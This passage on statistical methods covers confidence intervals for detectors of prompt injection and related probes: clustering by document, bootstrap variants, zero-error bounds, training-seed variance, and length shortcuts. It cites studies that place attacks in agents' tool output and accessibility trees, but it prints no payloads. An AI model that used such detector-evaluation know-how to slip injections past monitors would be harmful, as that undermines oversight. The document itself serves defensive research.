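In the first arrangement, some documents, such as the security manual, raise the scores of all their prompts. Drawing such a document twice adds an attack that is easy to rank correctly and a clean prompt that is hard to rank correctly, so the two effects partly cancel. In the third arrangement, some documents have attacks and clean prompts that are both easy to rank correctly, and others have ones that are both hard, so the effects add up. The formula is approximate, and with four documents its results are noticeably lower than the exact values. The bootstrap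 needs no separate covariance term, because a document's attacks and clean prompts always enter a resample together. Rutter (2000) applied the same idea to medical tests in *Bootstrap Estimation of Diagnostic Accuracy with Patient-Clustered Data*.

If the team resampled attacks and clean prompts separately, even by document, it would lose this covariance. The interval would be too wide for data like the first arrangement and too narrow for data like the third.

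Resampling whole documents also shifts the AUROC slightly. When a document is drawn twice, both copies of each attack are paired with both copies of each of its clean prompts, so the share of pairs from a single document rises. With 40 documents of equal size, that share rises from 2.5% to about 4.9% on average. If the AUROC were 0.98 for pairs within a document and 0.90 for pairs from different documents, the resampled AUROC would average 0.002 too high, which is harmless. With five documents, the shift would be 0.013. Comparing the average AUROC of the resamples with the original AUROC reveals the shift.

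### Resamples without attacks and clusters of unequal size

Every document in the running example has both classes, so every resample does too. A resample can lack a class when all rows from one item share a label, as in Jeon and colleagues' hold-out set. If only three of 40 clusters contain attacks, about 4% of resamples will contain none, and AUROC is undefined for those resamples.

Some programs silently skip resamples whose metric is undefined. This removes the resamples with the fewest attacks, so the team should at least count how many were skipped. When each cluster has a single label, it is better to draw the attack clusters and the clean clusters separately, keeping the original number of each. This matches how researchers build most detector test sets, because they choose the number of attacks in advance. It also loses no covariance, because no cluster contains both classes.

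Another option is to assign the worst possible value. Li and colleagues count a resample that cannot reach 95% detection as having an FPR of 1.0. This should never happen in their main test, because each trajectory has exactly one injected step, so every resample of 20 trajectories contains 20 attacks.

When clusters differ in size, the number of rows varies between resamples. If half of the team's 40 documents have one injected prompt each and half have nine, a resample has 200 injected prompts on average and usually between about 150 and 250. The team should not add or remove rows to restore the total to 200, because the number of prompts would also vary between new samples of documents. If it wants each document to count equally, it can average the documents' detection rates in each resample instead of pooling their prompts.

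In Li and colleagues' data, the longest trajectories supply many more clean rows than the shortest. As a check, the researchers also compared each injected step only with the clean version of the same step, which reduced the clean rows from 202 to 20. For the accessibility tree, the AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.755 and the interval was only 8% wider. For tool output, the AUROC hardly changed and the interval was 22% wider. Losing so many clean rows reduced precision only slightly, which suggests that the number of attacks and trajectories, 20 of each, limits the precision of this test.

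### Two detectors in the same resamples

To compare two detectors, the team computes the metric for both on each resample and records the difference. The percentiles of these differences give the interval. As with the paired version of Miller's formula, whatever affects both detectors alike largely cancels. If the metric requires a new threshold in each resample, the team sets one for each detector separately.

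Kirin makes such comparisons for probes that read the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning and predict whether its final answer will be correct. On one set of logic questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on word and character frequencies in the prompt and those tokens. Resampling whole questions and scoring both detectors on each resample gave an interval from 0.032 to 0.206 for the difference. The probe's AUROC was 0.012 lower than that of a fine-tuned language model that read the same text, but the interval for the difference (probe minus model) was −0.081 to 0.054, so it is unclear which is better.

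The two results being subtracted must come from the same bootstrap draw. In another comparison, Kirin measured how often a probe scores a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question in two versions of the Ouro model. The difference between the versions was 0.149. Kirin's original script sorted each version's bootstrap results before subtracting them, which gave an interval from 0.104 to 0.191. After Kirin paired the results by draw, the interval ran from 0.023 to 0.269.

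Sorting the results on each side pairs the lowest with the lowest, the second-lowest with the second-lowest, and so on, so the two sides appear to rise and fall together perfectly whatever the data. The width of the sorted interval (0.087) is close to the difference between the widths of the separate intervals (0.211 and 0.125). The corrected width of 0.246 is about what two unrelated samples would give. Pairing therefore gained almost no precision here, probably because the two models got different questions right and wrong.

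### Several answers to each question

Clustered data often have more than one level. For example, a researcher testing hallucination detectors may ask a model 170 questions and sample four answers to each. Kirin resamples the questions and keeps all the answers to each one.

Drawing questions first and then drawing four answers with replacement from each counts the randomness of the answers twice, because it already affects the question averages. The same applies to documents and prompts. In the running example, with a detection rate of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.031. Resampling both the documents and the five injected prompts within each would raise it to about 0.035.

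Resampling only the answers is correct when the claim is about a fixed set of questions. If a benchmark always uses the same 170 questions, the team may want to know how much the score would change if the model answered them again. It would then keep every question and resample the answers within each, which gives an interval that applies to those 170 questions but not to new ones.

If the team has decided to cluster by supplier, it draws suppliers and keeps all their documents and prompts.

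A metric that compares answers in pairs can produce related observations. Two correct and two wrong answers to one question make four pairs, and each answer appears in two of them. In Kirin's test on school mathematics, 93 problems supplied 253 pairs, and the probe ranked the correct answer higher in 53% of them. Resampling problems gave an interval from 0.450 to 0.613, about a third wider than 253 independent pairs would give. On logic questions, 73 pairs from 43 questions gave an interval from 0.636 to 0.831, almost the same width as independent pairs would give.

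### Documents crossed with attack templates

When the team reuses 20 templates across its documents, grouping prompts by document and grouping them by template produce overlapping groups, with neither nested in the other. Resampling only documents captures the variation between documents but keeps nearly the same mix of templates in every resample. Likewise, resampling only templates captures the variation between templates but keeps nearly the same mix of documents.

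*The Pigeonhole Bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) proposes a method for such data. To apply it, the team draws 40 documents with replacement and, separately, 20 templates with replacement. It then weights each injected prompt by the number of times its document was drawn multiplied by the number of times its template was drawn. A prompt whose document was drawn twice and whose template was drawn three times counts six times, and a prompt whose template was never drawn drops out. Clean prompts have no template, so the team weights them by their document's count alone.

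Suppose the test has 200 injected prompts, five per document and ten per template, and a detection rate of 0.90. Suppose also that documents account for 10% of the variance in outcomes, templates for 20%, and features of single prompts for the rest. The standard errors are then approximately as follows:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Resample single prompts | 0.021 |
| Resample documents | 0.025 |
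| Resample templates | 0.035 |
| Pigeonhole bootstrap | 0.048 |
| True value for new documents and new templates | 0.038 |

The team followed the usual advice by resampling only documents, but this understates the standard error by a third. The pigeonhole bootstrap is conservative. It multiplies two random counts, so variation specific to single prompts enters the variance about three times, which overstates the standard error. The overstatement shrinks when documents and templates account for more of the variance or when each supplies more prompts.

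A more exact alternative adds the variances from resampling documents and from resampling templates, then subtracts the variance from resampling single prompts, which the sum counts twice. Here that gives a standard error of √(0.025² + 0.035² − 0.021²) = 0.038. In a small test the estimated variance can be too low or even negative, so the pigeonhole bootstrap is safer.

The trajectories in Li and colleagues' study are also crossed with attack templates. Each kind of attack used five templates in three positions, for 15 combinations. When Li and colleagues held out one combination at a time, the AUROC for tool output ranged from 0.233 to 1.000. Some of this spread is chance, because 80 attacks leave only about five per combination. But resampling trajectories doesn't draw new templates, so the interval for tool output applies to new trajectories with attacks from the same small set of templates.

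### Resampling trajectories and resampling single prompts

Two studies from 2026 used different methods: Li and colleagues used the cluster bootstrap, and Shire and Kim used the row bootstrap. Li and colleagues divided their 80 trajectories into 48 for training, 12 for validation and 20 for testing. They drew 20 test trajectories with replacement 1,000 times, kept all steps of each, and recomputed the AUROC each time from the same probe's scores. Shire and Kim resampled single prompts 10,000 times.

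| | Trajectory bootstrap | Example-level bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Unit drawn | browsing trajectory | single prompt |
| Resamples | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Test data | 222 steps from 20 trajectories | 872 harmless prompts from public collections |
| Metric | AUROC, attacks in the accessibility tree | FPR |
| Estimate | 0.705 | 0.314 |
| 95% interval | 0.600 to 0.818 | 0.288 to 0.342 |

The number of resamples matters much less than the unit being resampled. Rerunning the program typically moves the ends of an interval by about 8% of a standard error with 1,000 resamples and about 3% with 10,000. For the accessibility tree, 8% of a standard error is less than 0.005. More resamples reduce this simulation error but add no information about new trajectories.

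For attacks in tool output, the AUROC was 0.771, with a trajectory bootstrap interval of 0.630 to 0.902. Hanley and McNeil's approximation, commonly used for unrelated rows, would give about 0.65 to 0.90 for tool output and 0.57 to 0.84 for the accessibility tree. The bootstrap interval was slightly wider than the approximation for tool output and narrower for the accessibility tree. A negative covariance between the clean and injected steps of a trajectory could explain the narrower interval, but so could the approximation's assumptions about the scores or the small number of trajectories. A baseline that used prompt length and three other simple features beat the probe on both kinds of text attack.

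Whether Shire and Kim's intervals are too narrow depends on the test set. The 872 harmless prompts in the table, which discuss subjects such as security or system prompts, are separate prompts from three public collections. The interval is therefore sound for more prompts from the same mix. It doesn't cover prompts from a new collection, where the rate could be quite different, since the classifier flagged 37% of the prompts from one collection, 18% from another and 5% from the third.

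The benchmark includes another 600 harmless prompts, written for it in eight families of 75, such as attack analysis, guardrail design and fiction. The FPR on these was 0.481, with an interval from 0.447 to 0.515. If the detector does much better on some families than on others, this interval is too narrow for a claim about new kinds of harmless prompt. With 75 prompts per family, even a within-family correlation of 0.05 would make the correct interval more than twice as wide. For a claim about these same eight families in equal shares, the team could instead resample prompts within each family.

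The prompts in the main test set are more closely related, since every harmless prompt and many of the attacks are paraphrases of seed prompts. Shire and Kim's interval for F1, 0.986 to 0.992, is therefore probably too narrow. They do not report how many test rows come from each seed, so we can't tell by how much. If each seed supplied three rows with a correlation of 0.5, the correct interval would be about 1.4 times as wide. They give no bootstrap interval for the set with three altered versions of each seed prompt.

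These data have a second, crossed source of variation, because five separately trained versions of each neural classifier scored the same prompts. For the FPR of 0.314, the standard deviation between versions was 0.053, so the average of five has a standard error of about 0.023 from training alone. The bootstrap over prompts implies a standard error of only 0.014.

The difference affected one of their conclusions. Shire and Kim added harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data of a smaller classifier, and its FPR on the public prompts fell from 0.461 to 0.390. The bootstrap over prompts gave an interval from −0.084 to −0.058 for the change, which excludes zero, but a paired t-test across the five training runs gave a p-value of 0.13. They treat the tests across runs as the appropriate ones and call the reduction suggestive, which is right for a claim about the training method.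 The interval over prompts applies to the average change across these five pairs of trained classifiers, and another five pairs could show a different change.

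## What a clustered confidence interval leaves out

The cluster bootstrap estimates how much a trained detector's score would vary if the test used other documents from the same source. The interval is too narrow when there are few documents or the detector makes no errors. At any sample size, it also leaves out variation from training the detector.

### Coverage with few clusters

The coverage of a 95% interval is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true value. With few clusters, the percentile interval's coverage falls below 95%, partly because the bootstrap measures how far the documents' rates lie from their own average, which is closer to them than the true rate is. With k clusters, this makes the standard error too small by a factor of √((k − 1)/k). In the five-document example, where the detector caught 15 of 20 attacks, the bootstrap gave a standard error of 0.173,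 and the corrected figure is 0.194.

The standard error is also an estimate, and it is often much too low when there are only a handful of documents. An interval based on the t distribution adjusts for this by replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.78 for five clusters, 2.26 for ten and 2.02 for 40. The percentile interval has no such adjustment.

Qiu also measured the coverage of the cluster bootstrap, using draws of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic and of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. The last column below is calculated for equal-sized clusters with normally distributed scores.

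| Pool | Clusters drawn | Measured coverage | Calculated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 50 templates | 97% | 94% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 20 templates | 93% | 93% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 10 templates | 85% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 8 repositories | 91% | 89% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 repositories | 82% | 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2 repositories | 53% | 50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1 repository | 0% | 0% |

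The shortfall at ten templates is probably larger than calculated because the templates came from three difficulty levels, with only three or four in each. With two clusters, a percentile interval can't extend beyond the two clusters' scores, so it misses the true score whenever both are above it or both are below it. With one cluster, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. An interval that treated the 40 tasks as independent still had 83% coverage with one repository, since tasks from the same repository are only weakly correlated. So clustering is not always safer when there are almost no clusters.

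A test with few documents is also likely to miss a rare kind. If one document in 20 resembles the security manual, a test with five documents has a 77% chance of containing none, and a test with 40 has a 13% chance. If a kind is missing, no calculation on the test data can recover how the detector would have performed on it.

### Remedies and the metrics they suit

The simplest remedy is to compute one detection rate per document and treat these rates as the data. The interval is their average plus or minus the t multiplier times their standard deviation divided by √k, where k is the number of documents. For the five documents, that is 0.75 ± 0.54, or 0.21 to 1.29. A rate can't exceed 1, so the method's assumption that the rates are roughly normal has failed, but a wide interval is still appropriate because five documents can establish little. For AUROC, the method works only if the team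 computes a separate AUROC inside each document, which ignores comparisons between documents.

The cluster jackknife handles the ordinary AUROC. The team removes one document at a time, recomputes the metric each time, and calculates

SE = √( (k − 1)/k · Σ (Mᵢ − M̄)² )

where Mᵢ is the metric without document i and M̄ is the average of these values. In the earlier four-document AUROC example, when high-scoring attacks share documents with high-scoring clean prompts, the jackknife gives 0.096, compared with 0.083 from all possible resamples. MacKinnon and colleagues report that in regression, simulations typically favour the jackknife over the other standard variance formulas, though it is sometimes too cautious.

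The jackknife assumes that removing one document changes the metric only a little. The detection rate at 1% FPR can violate this assumption. Suppose again that the rate is 70% with all 40 documents and 90% without the security manual. The jackknife then gives a standard error of 0.195, about twice the bootstrap's 0.096, because removing one document produces the whole 20-point jump.

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every document in every resample. To test whether the true detection rate could be 80%, the team subtracts 0.8 from each outcome, then randomly flips the signs of the results, with all results from the same document flipped together. Repeating this many times shows how unusual the observed average is. The interval contains every rate that the test does not reject. The method suits a detection rate or FPR because each can be estimated by a regression with only a constant. With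 five documents there are only 32 sign patterns, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and the test can never reject at the 5% level.

A Bayesian hierarchical model describes how rates differ between documents. The model in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ). Here θ is the overall rate, and a small d means that clusters differ a lot. A program draws many pairs of θ and d from a prior distribution, weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts, and takes the interval from the weighted values of θ.

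In their simulations, this was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size, while intervals based on Miller's clustered standard error had too little coverage on small samples. The comparison favoured the model, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same distributions they used to fit it. Their prior also favours strong clustering. The intraclass correlation in this model is 1/(d + 1), so their prior gives it a median of 0.59 and only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being below 0.1. With five documents, such a prior would noticeably affect the interval, so a team that expects a correlation of 0.3 should choose a different prior.

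Qiu's method, which widens ordinary intervals using a correlation taken from other data, also helps when there are few clusters. On SWE-bench Verified, it restored coverage to 94% or 95%, even with a single repository. It worked less well for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds, where coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. This is a reason to be cautious about using it for other metrics that are not simple averages, such as AUROC.

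| Method | Main assumption | Detection rate or FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| t interval on document rates | rates are roughly normal | yes | only within documents |
| Cluster jackknife with t multiplier | no document changes the metric abruptly | yes | yes |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | the metric is a regression coefficient | yes | no |
| Hierarchical model | the chosen distributions and prior are suitable | yes | needs a model of the scores |
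| Correlation from other data | the other documents are similar | yes | untested by Qiu |

For AUROC with about 10 to 30 documents, the jackknife with a t multiplier is a sensible default. With fewer, it is better to report each document's result and collect more documents.

### No misses and no false alarms

Suppose the detector catches all five injections in each of 20 test documents. Every bootstrap resample then has a detection rate of 100%, so the bootstrap interval is [100%, 100%]. The t and jackknife intervals also have zero width, because they depend on differences in detection rate between documents and there are none.

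An exact binomial interval doesn't have this problem. If the detector catches every prompt from a share p of all such documents, the chance of 20 successes in 20 is p²⁰. The 95% interval includes every p for which this chance is at least 2.5%, so its lower end is 0.025^(1/20), or 0.83. The detection rate over prompts is at least as high as the share of documents with no misses, so 0.83 is a valid lower limit however strongly the prompts are correlated.

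If all 100 prompts were independent, the lower limit would be 0.96. The team can't tell from perfect results which limit is closer to the truth, because estimating the correlation requires some misses. With a correlation of 0.3, taken from earlier data, the 100 prompts carry about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the lower limit is about 0.92.

The same reasoning gives the rule of three for false alarms. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate compatible with the result at one-sided 95% confidence:

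n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n

To support an FPR below 0.1%, the team therefore needs about 3,000 independent clusters with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one. Three thousand clean prompts from 600 documents are not enough unless the prompts are practically unrelated, because 600 clusters with no false alarms support an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.5%. The team's 40 test documents, with no false alarms, would support an upper limit of about 7%.

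Under one choice of error weights, Kramár and colleagues report an FPR of 0.00% for three probes on harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The published rates for this test set are all multiples of 1/61, so it probably has 61 conversations. If so, the upper confidence limit on each probe's FPR is about 5%, even if the conversations are unrelated.

Bowyer and colleagues show that ordinary intervals can be too narrow even when a score is well below 100%. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 independent questions and true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely on small tests, while the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval performed well.

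Confidence intervals are harder to get right for good detectors, because their true rates are near 100%. A detector that catches 98% of attacks has a 13% chance of catching all 100 in a test of independent attacks. The normal interval is then [1, 1], which excludes the true rate, so its coverage is at most 87%. For F1, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing the shares of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives from a Bayesian model and computing F1 on each draw. This avoids the bootstrap's low coverage, but it treats rows as independent even when they share a document.

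### Variation from training the detector again

The intervals so far apply to one trained detector. If the team claims that its training method produces good detectors, it must also consider how much the result depends on training. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, separate the two parts:

variance of the score = average test-set variance for a fixed detector + variance of true performance between trained detectors

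The second part can come from the choice of training documents or from the random seed that sets a neural network's starting weights. Papers often report a spread "over seeds" without making clear which of these changed. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used ten seeds for some of their probes, and each seed reshuffled the dataset splits, so their spread includes the effect of which few positive examples a probe trained on. Kramár and colleagues varied only the starting weights.

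Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, a weighted average of error rates in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. Choosing this seed over the one with the median validation loss lowered test loss by 0.008 on average across designs, but the median reduction was only 0.003. The choice of design mattered more. With the median seed, test loss was 0.064 for a linear probe and, for the best design, 0.027 according to their table or 0.025 according to their text.

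How much the seed matters depends on the design. For the linear probe, the best of 100 seeds had a test loss only 0.003 below the median. For the two most variable designs, the difference was about 0.05, and choosing the seed by validation loss captured only part of that gain.

To compare designs, the researchers resampled the trained seeds, picked the seed with the lowest validation loss for each design, and recorded which design's pick had the lower test loss. Their selected probe beat both linear probes in every resample. It also beat an ordinary attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, in more than 99.6% of resamples. It beat a design found by an automated search in only 51%, so neither of those two was clearly better.

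These percentages describe what would happen if the researchers trained 100 new seeds and tested them on the same prompts. The test prompts never change between resamples, so a win in every resample doesn't mean the probe would win on every new sample of prompts. The probes' error bars in the study's main comparison have the same limit, because they come from 20,000 smoothed resamples of the seeds with the test set fixed. The error bars for the prompted language models are binomial intervals that treat test rows as independent.

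Kramár and colleagues explain this difference and argue that seed selection is the dominant uncertainty for probes. But a finite test set also makes a probe's error rate uncertain, and the probes' bars leave this out. The language models' bars are probably too narrow as well, because one test set applies a list of jailbreak techniques to the same harmful prompts, so its rows are related both by prompt and by technique. The two kinds of bar therefore can't show whether a probe and a language model differ reliably. A paired bootstrap over source prompts, repeated for a sample of seeds, would show whether they do.

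### The spread across cross-validation folds

Five-fold grouped cross-validation gives the team five detection rates. These rates are not independent, so dividing their standard deviation by √5 does not give a valid standard error. Any two of the detectors share three-quarters of their training documents, and each fold's test documents are also used to train the other four detectors.

*Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) sets out an analysis of this problem by Bengio and Grandvalet (2004). For n rows in folds of m, let σ² be the variance of one row's error, ω the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and γ the covariance of two errors in different folds. Counting the pairs, as for the design effect, gives the variance of the average error:

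σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n

The estimate calculated from the spread across folds is wrong by exactly γ on average, and too small if γ is positive. A positive γ moves the error rates of all the folds up or down together, which leaves their spread unchanged. From a single run, the team can't distinguish such a shared shift from a higher or lower true error rate. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimator based on a single run is unbiased for every kind of data. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) notes that the same problem applies to repeated random splits.

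Using the errors of single rows instead of fold averages doesn't solve the problem. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a classifier with 90 observations and 1,000 features. Probes trained on few examples also tend to have far more features than observations. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Their remedy, nested cross-validation, repeats cross-validation inside the training data to estimate the missing covariance. When prompts are related, the inner folds must also keep each document's prompts together.

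Bates and colleagues also prove that, for linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets more accurately than it estimates the error of the model trained on the actual data, which is the model a developer will ship. A team that wants an interval for its final detector should therefore keep a separate set of test documents.

Repeated grouped splits, each with a new random assignment of documents, make the average depend less on one lucky or unlucky split. If σ² is now the variance of a single split's result and τ is the covariance between two splits, the average of K splits has variance

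σ²/K + (K − 1)τ/K

which approaches τ as K grows. A common approximation sets τ to σ² times the share of data held out. With 20% held out, five splits reduce the variance to 36% of its single-split value, 20 splits to 24%, and no number of splits to below 20%. Dividing the standard deviation across splits by √K ignores this floor and would eventually give a standard error of almost zero.

Eve and colleagues found that extra splits can help more than this approximation suggests. On real data with 20% held out, 20 splits reduced test-set noise as much as a test set up to 11 times larger would have. Their rows were independent and their measure excludes differences in true performance between trained models, so the figure doesn't apply directly to documents with many variants.

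*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) describes the floor as sampling variance, which comes from the data, and distinguishes it from split noise, which comes from the random assignment to folds. Repeating the splits removes only split noise, because the team still has the same 200 documents. Repeating them is especially useful for AUROC, because an average over five folds uses only pairs in which the attack and the clean prompt fall in the same fold, about a fifth of all pairs. New splits add other pairs without comparing scores from differently trained detectors.

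### Keeping the cost manageable

To account for all the uncertainty, a team would have to resample the documents, split them again, retrain the detector and test it, hundreds of times. This is infeasible for a large fine-tuned network. Most teams don't need the full procedure, because a buyer of one finished detector doesn't care how another training run would have turned out. Resampling the test documents, without retraining, is enough to estimate the uncertainty in that detector's performance.

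For claims about a training method, the compute needed for retraining depends on the type of detector. Retraining a probe takes little compute if the hidden states are saved to disk, as Kramár and colleagues did. The team can resample its 160 training documents with replacement 20 times, retrain the probe each time, and score it on the same 40 test documents. If the team also splits off validation data, it must keep all copies of a document on the same side of the split. The spread in scores somewhat overstates the effect of the training sample, because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct documents.

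For a fine-tuned network, five runs with different seeds are a reasonable start. The standard deviation they give is rough, since the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, but it is often enough to show where more effort would help. For example, if the standard error from test documents is 0.031 and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.02, the combined uncertainty for one new training run is √(0.031² + 0.02²) = 0.037. Removing the seed variation completely would reduce this less than doubling the number of test documents.

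The larger source of variation differs between studies. Eve and colleagues cite Bouthillier and colleagues (2021), who identify data splitting as the main source of variation in benchmark results. That is plausible for linear probes tested on a few dozen documents. In Shire and Kim's test on 872 harmless prompts, however, results varied more between training runs than they did when prompts were resampled. A pilot with a few seeds and one cluster bootstrap is a better guide than either result.

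The team can state what its interval holds fixed. In the running example, it could write: "The detector caught 90% of 200 injected prompts from 40 new documents (95% interval 84% to 96%, clustered by document). The interval treats the trained detector, its threshold and the set of attack templates as fixed. Across five training seeds, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points."

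## Length as a shortcut and scoring within length bands

A detector could catch 90% of the injected prompts in new documents just by measuring length, because inserting a payload (the passage with the attacker's instruction) makes any prompt longer. Attacks therefore tend to be longer than clean prompts in both the training and the test data. A grouped split removes the benefit of memorising particular documents, but the rule "long prompts are attacks" works equally well on new ones. Resampling documents would then give a narrow confidence interval around a misleading score.

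Detectors can easily learn to use prompt length, because word counts rise with length and a language model's hidden states vary with a token's position. In real traffic, a detector that treats long prompts as attacks would flag long harmless contracts and miss one-line attacks. Attackers could also evade it by writing shorter prompts.

### An AUROC of 0.80 from length alone

Suppose that 160 of the team's 200 injected test prompts are long and 40 are short, while 40 of the 200 clean prompts are long and 160 are short. A detector gives every long prompt a score of 1 and every short prompt a score of 0. The 40,000 pairs of injected and clean prompts divide as follows:

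| | 40 long clean prompts | 160 short clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 160 long injected prompts | 6,400 ties | 25,600 ranked correctly |
| 40 short injected prompts | 1,600 ranked wrongly | 6,400 ties |

Ties count half, so the AUROC is (25,600 + 6,400) / 40,000 = 0.80. The team also scores each range of lengths, or length band, separately. Every pair within a band is a tie, so the AUROC there is 0.50. The pooled AUROC is high because 68% of the pairs compare a long prompt with a short one, and the injected prompt is the long one in nearly all of those.

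A second detector ignores length and reads the content imperfectly. It flags 80% of injected prompts and 20% of clean ones in both bands. Its pooled AUROC is also 0.80, but its results within the bands are quite different:

| | Length detector, short | Length detector, long | Content detector, short | Content detector, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Detection rate | 0% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
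| FPR | 0% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

The error rates use one threshold for all lengths, as in deployment. They are worth reporting alongside the AUROCs because a detector can rank prompts well within every band and still flag far more clean prompts in one band than in another.

Pooling can also make a detector look worse than it is. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018), in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve*, give examples for medical tests that carry over directly if "diseased" becomes "injected" and their covariate (a background variable such as age) becomes length. In one set of examples, the disease raises the average score by 0.25, the covariate raises it by its own value, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. The AUROC at any fixed covariate value is then 0.72. The pooled AUROC, calculated from their distributions, depends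 on how the covariate differs between the groups:

| Average covariate in the diseased group | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.4 higher than in the healthy group | 0.91 |
| the same | 0.70 |
| 0.4 lower | 0.38 |

The result in the last row could arise if a team collected short attacks and long harmless documents and used a detector whose scores rise with length. The detector would appear worse than guessing overall, even though it separates the classes fairly well at every length.

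### A baseline that knows only the length

The first check is to train a classifier on length alone, using the same training and test documents as the detector, and compute the same metrics. If this classifier does about as well as the detector, the test can't show that the detector uses content. The team should count tokens with the detector's tokenizer, because another tokenizer can split the same text into a different number of tokens.

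A logistic regression on length assumes that the chance of an attack only rises or only falls with length, which may be wrong. Kirin tested whether length could explain the results of a probe that picks the best of several candidate answers. Picking the longest answer was right 26% of the time and picking the shortest 23%, both below the 28% for a random pick. The best answers may tend to be of middling length, and if so, a rule that picks middling lengths could still beat chance. A shallow decision tree on length, or a separate indicator for each length band, would detect such a pattern.

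Faults in how a dataset is built can also link length to the labels. In an early test on 170 school mathematics problems, Kirin predicted from a model's reasoning whether its final answer would be correct. Three length measurements gave an AUROC of 0.687, compared with 0.745 for a probe on the hidden states. Kirin later found two such faults. The script cut each text off before the first appearance of the correct number, so the amount of text the detectors saw depended partly on the label. The model also had a limit of 224 tokens, and many answers that ran out of space were counted as wrong. When Kirin repeated the procedure on 600 other problems, 747 of 2,400 answers were right but had been labelled wrong. A surprisingly high baseline score is therefore a reason to check the labels as well as the detector.

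### Four numbers that separate the classes perfectly

Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression on four numbers for each browsing step: its position in the trajectory, the trajectory's total number of steps, the prompt's length in tokens, and the difference between that length and the length of the clean prompt for the same step. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Where the attack is | Four numbers | Hidden-state probe |
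|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 1.000 | 0.771 |
| Accessibility tree | 1.000 | 0.705 |
| Banner on the screenshot | 0.614 | 0.998 |

The fourth number, the token difference between a step and its clean version, guarantees the 1.000. It is zero for clean steps and always positive for attacks in the tool output or accessibility tree, so any threshold between zero and the smallest addition separates the classes perfectly, regardless of the payload's content. A banner is part of the image and adds practically no tokens, so the difference doesn't help detect it. The remaining 0.614 probably comes from how the steps were sampled. Every trajectory supplies one attack, never at its final step, but longer trajectories supply more clean steps, so a step's position and its trajectory's length are slightly informative about whether it contains an attack.

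This baseline can't run on live traffic because a deployed detector has no clean copy of the incoming prompt to subtract. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using only the other three numbers on deployment logs. They treat the 1.000 as evidence that the test on text attacks can't show whether a probe recognises malicious content.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the 1.000 adds little support to it. The length difference would separate the classes perfectly in any test set made by inserting text into clean prompts, even one on which a detector did recognise the instructions. The difference also can't explain the probe's score, since the probe sees one prompt at a time and scored much lower than 1.000.

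Absolute length is a more informative baseline than the number of tokens added, because a detector can measure it. Suppose the host documents are spread evenly between 100 and 1,000 tokens and every payload adds 50. Ranking the prompts by tokens added gives an AUROC of 1.00, but ranking them by absolute length gives only 0.55, because the documents' lengths vary by far more than 50 tokens. Length would be a minor concern in such a test. If the documents were spread evenly between 100 and 200 tokens instead, ranking by absolute length would give 0.875.

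### Padding the clean prompts

A more direct test removes the difference in length. For each injected prompt, the team takes the clean version of the document and inserts a harmless passage at the same place, with the same number of tokens as the injection. A detector that responds only to length gives the padded and injected prompts the same scores, so the AUROC between them is 0.50. Comparing the FPR on the padded prompts with the FPR on the original clean prompts shows how many false alarms the extra text causes.

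The harmless passages should vary and resemble the payloads in format and tone. A detector trained on prompts that are all padded with the same sentence can learn to recognise that sentence. If the training data include padded prompts, the test needs passages that did not appear in training, for the same reason that it needs new attack templates.

Li and colleagues made an approximate comparison of this kind. They wrote harmless counterparts to their text attacks, such as a link labelled "Skip to main content" or a note about a rate limit. The average prompt length was between 588 and 627 tokens in all four conditions. They then compared each probe's scores on the attacked steps with its scores on the harmless counterparts from the same trajectories:

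| Where the text is | AUROC, attack against harmless text | 95% interval | Trajectories where the harmless text scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 0.355 | 0.232 to 0.493 | 70% |
| Tool output | 0.362 | 0.211 to 0.520 | 85% |

At roughly equal length, the probes tended to score harmless text higher than the attacks. Li and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the probes ignore content, because the study has no harmless text of exactly the same length as the attacks. The comparison also rests on only 20 test trajectories and five harmless texts for each location.

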